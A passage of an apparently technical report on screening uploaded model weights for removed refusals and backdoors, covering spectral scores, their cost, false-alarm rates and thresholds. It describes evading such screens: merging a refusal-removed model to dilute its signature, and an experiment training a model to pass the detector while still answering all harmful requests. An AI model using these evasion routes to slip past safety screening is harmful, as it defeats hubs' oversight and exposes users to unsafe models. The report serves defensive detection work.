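y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀)

Subtracting the base is essential because the full weights of the fine-tunes are almost parallel and would give unstable estimates. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The auditor has to supply a list of possible parents, and the proportions will be misleading if the list omits the real ones.

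Merging can lower E1, the top-direction energy, enough to hide a refusal edit. Suppose a merge gives equal weight to a refusal-removed model, whose rank-one update has a norm of 1, and an ordinary fine-tune, whose update has a norm of 3 and no dominant direction. If the two updates are perpendicular, the merged update has an energy of 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, of which the edit contributes only 10%. E1 would fall from 1 to about 0.1, well below Hurtado's cut-off of 0.5. If the hub can identify the merge's parents, it can score each one separately.

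### What a decomposition costs

For an n by n matrix, the standard algorithm needs about (8/3)n³ additions and multiplications to find the singular values. With n = 4096, that is 183 billion operations. Computing the singular vectors too takes about 22n³, or 1.5 trillion. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is the larger, the singular values alone take about 4mn² − (4/3)n³. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven matrices each:

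| Matrices in each layer | Shape | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Query and attention-output | 4096 × 4096 | 0.37 trillion |
| Key and value | 1024 × 4096 | 0.03 trillion |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 4096 × 14336 | 2.61 trillion |
| All 32 layers | – | 96 trillion |

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion per token for this model. A safety test of 300 requests, each with a 50-token prompt and a 200-token answer, would take about 1,200 trillion operations. Computing every singular value takes about one-twelfth as many.

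The saving is smaller in practice, because graphics cards generate many answers at once very efficiently but handle singular value decompositions poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues needed up to six minutes to compute the spectral signature of a seven-billion-parameter model, which would cost up to 18 cents at the $1.80 an hour Ritch paid for a graphics card. Ritch estimates that a lineage method running 128 prompts with many five-token completions would cost $21 for a thousand eight-billion-parameter models, or about two cents each. A safety test generates more text and needs a judge, but would probably still cost less than a dollar per model.

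Ritch also estimates that comparing a thousand such models by a method based on singular vectors would cost $4,296. That covers almost 500,000 pairs, at under a cent per pair, whereas a screen would compare each upload with only one parent. For a model of this size, neither a full decomposition nor a few hundred prompts is expensive, and the decomposition isn't reliably cheaper.

Weights-only screening has a clear advantage when the test needs little computation or the model is very large. E1 needs only the largest singular value of ΔW and the sum of its squared entries. An auditor can find the largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by ΔW and then by ΔW's transpose. Fifty rounds on a 4096 by 4096 matrix take 3.4 billion operations, about a fiftieth of what computing all the singular values would take. E1 also uses only the output matrices in the middle third of the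 layers, which make up about 1.7 of this model's 16 gigabytes. Running a very large model may require several graphics cards, but an auditor can load and check its matrices one at a time.

LoRA adapters offer the largest saving. The update is BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. A QR factorisation writes a thin matrix as a matrix with perpendicular columns of length one, times a small r by r matrix. Applying it to B and to the transpose of A gives

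B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, so BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ and Q₂ᵀ doesn't change the nonzero singular values, so the auditor only has to decompose the r by r matrix R₁R₂ᵀ. For a 4096 by 4096 update of rank 16, the two QR factorisations take about 4.2 million operations, and the small decomposition adds very little. That is roughly 40,000 times less work than finding the singular values of the full matrix. The file is also small, at 84 megabytes for a rank-16 adapter covering all seven types of matrix in Llama 3.1 8B.

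### False alarms among 10,000 uploads

In Hurtado's test on held-out model families, E1 detected 72% of refusal-removed models and flagged 11% of benign edits. The table applies those rates to 10,000 uploads.

| | 1% degraded | 10% degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded models flagged | 72 | 720 |
| Healthy models flagged | 1,089 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6% | 42% |
| Degraded models missed | 28 | 280 |

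Nobody knows which column better matches a real hub. The false positive rate is also uncertain, and its 95% interval of 3 to 22% gives about 300 to 2,200 false alarms in the first column. The 72% detection rate applies only to direct refusal removal, so the screen would probably miss more of the degraded models if many had lost their safety through fine-tuning.

Detecting more of the degraded models would hardly improve the first column. Hurtado's combined score, which requires running the model, detects 90% at the same false positive rate, but only 8% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at a 72% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7%. Showing with 95% confidence that a screen's rate was that low would require testing it on about 410 benign models and getting no false positives.

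### One score for each threat

No single score covers everything that a hub might worry about:

| Score | Best suited to | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Top-direction energy (E1) | Refusal removal by a direct edit | Edits spread over many directions; merges |
| Signed comparison with reference updates (TRACE) | SFT on harmful answers | Backdoors; DPO is untested |
| Word lists from the update | Backdoors that promote a telltale word | Subtle changes; adapters that change only attention matrices |

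None of them has reliably detected safety lost by accident during harmless fine-tuning.

Each score also needs a separate threshold for each training method. A rank-8 LoRA adapter can't have an E1 below 0.125, while Altaf measured values of 0.04 to 0.10 for full fine-tuning runs on ordinary text. A cut-off of 0.11 would therefore flag every rank-8 adapter and none of those runs. TRACE scores shift with the learning rate and the number of steps, and Paul's classifier failed to transfer from DPO adapters to steering-derived ones. Thresholds also depend on the parent model, because the bulk of an update holds most of the energy in some model families and very little in others.

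A hub could make a few hundred harmless fine-tunes for each popular parent model and training method, and set a threshold that flags only 1% of them. It would then have to work out which method each uploader used. Unless rounding obscures it, a low rank is usually enough to identify a LoRA update, even one merged into the weights, but DPO is harder to tell from SFT.

A determined uploader could also try to train a model to meet the thresholds. Hurtado fine-tuned a small Qwen model to lower the combined score. The model's E1 fell to 0.29 and its activations looked like those of a model with intact refusals, but it gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful requests in the test. It kept nearly all its general knowledge, scoring 58% on MMLU against 59% for the original. Hurtado tested the attack on only one model, and it required access to the detector, but a hub that published its screening method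 would give uploaders much of what they need.

### What a flag should trigger

With error rates like these, a flag justifies testing a model but not removing it. Hurtado likewise recommends flags "prompting review rather than rejection". In the first column of the table, the hub would run behavioural tests on 1,161 models instead of 10,000, but would miss 28 of the 100 degraded ones. That trade-off makes sense for adapters and very large models, where the weight check takes far less compute than running the model. For ordinary eight-billion-parameter uploads, the hub could run the safety test on every model and use the weight score as additional evidence, for example by running a longer test when the two disagree.

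If the behavioural test confirms that refusals are missing, the hub still has to decide what to do, since its rules may allow such models. It could label the model's page so that users know what they are downloading, and it would not have to judge the uploader's intentions.

The hub should also not give unflagged models a badge like the "ok" Hugging Face gives files that pass its malware scan. If 10% of uploads were degraded, about one in thirty models that passed this screen would still have lost their refusals.
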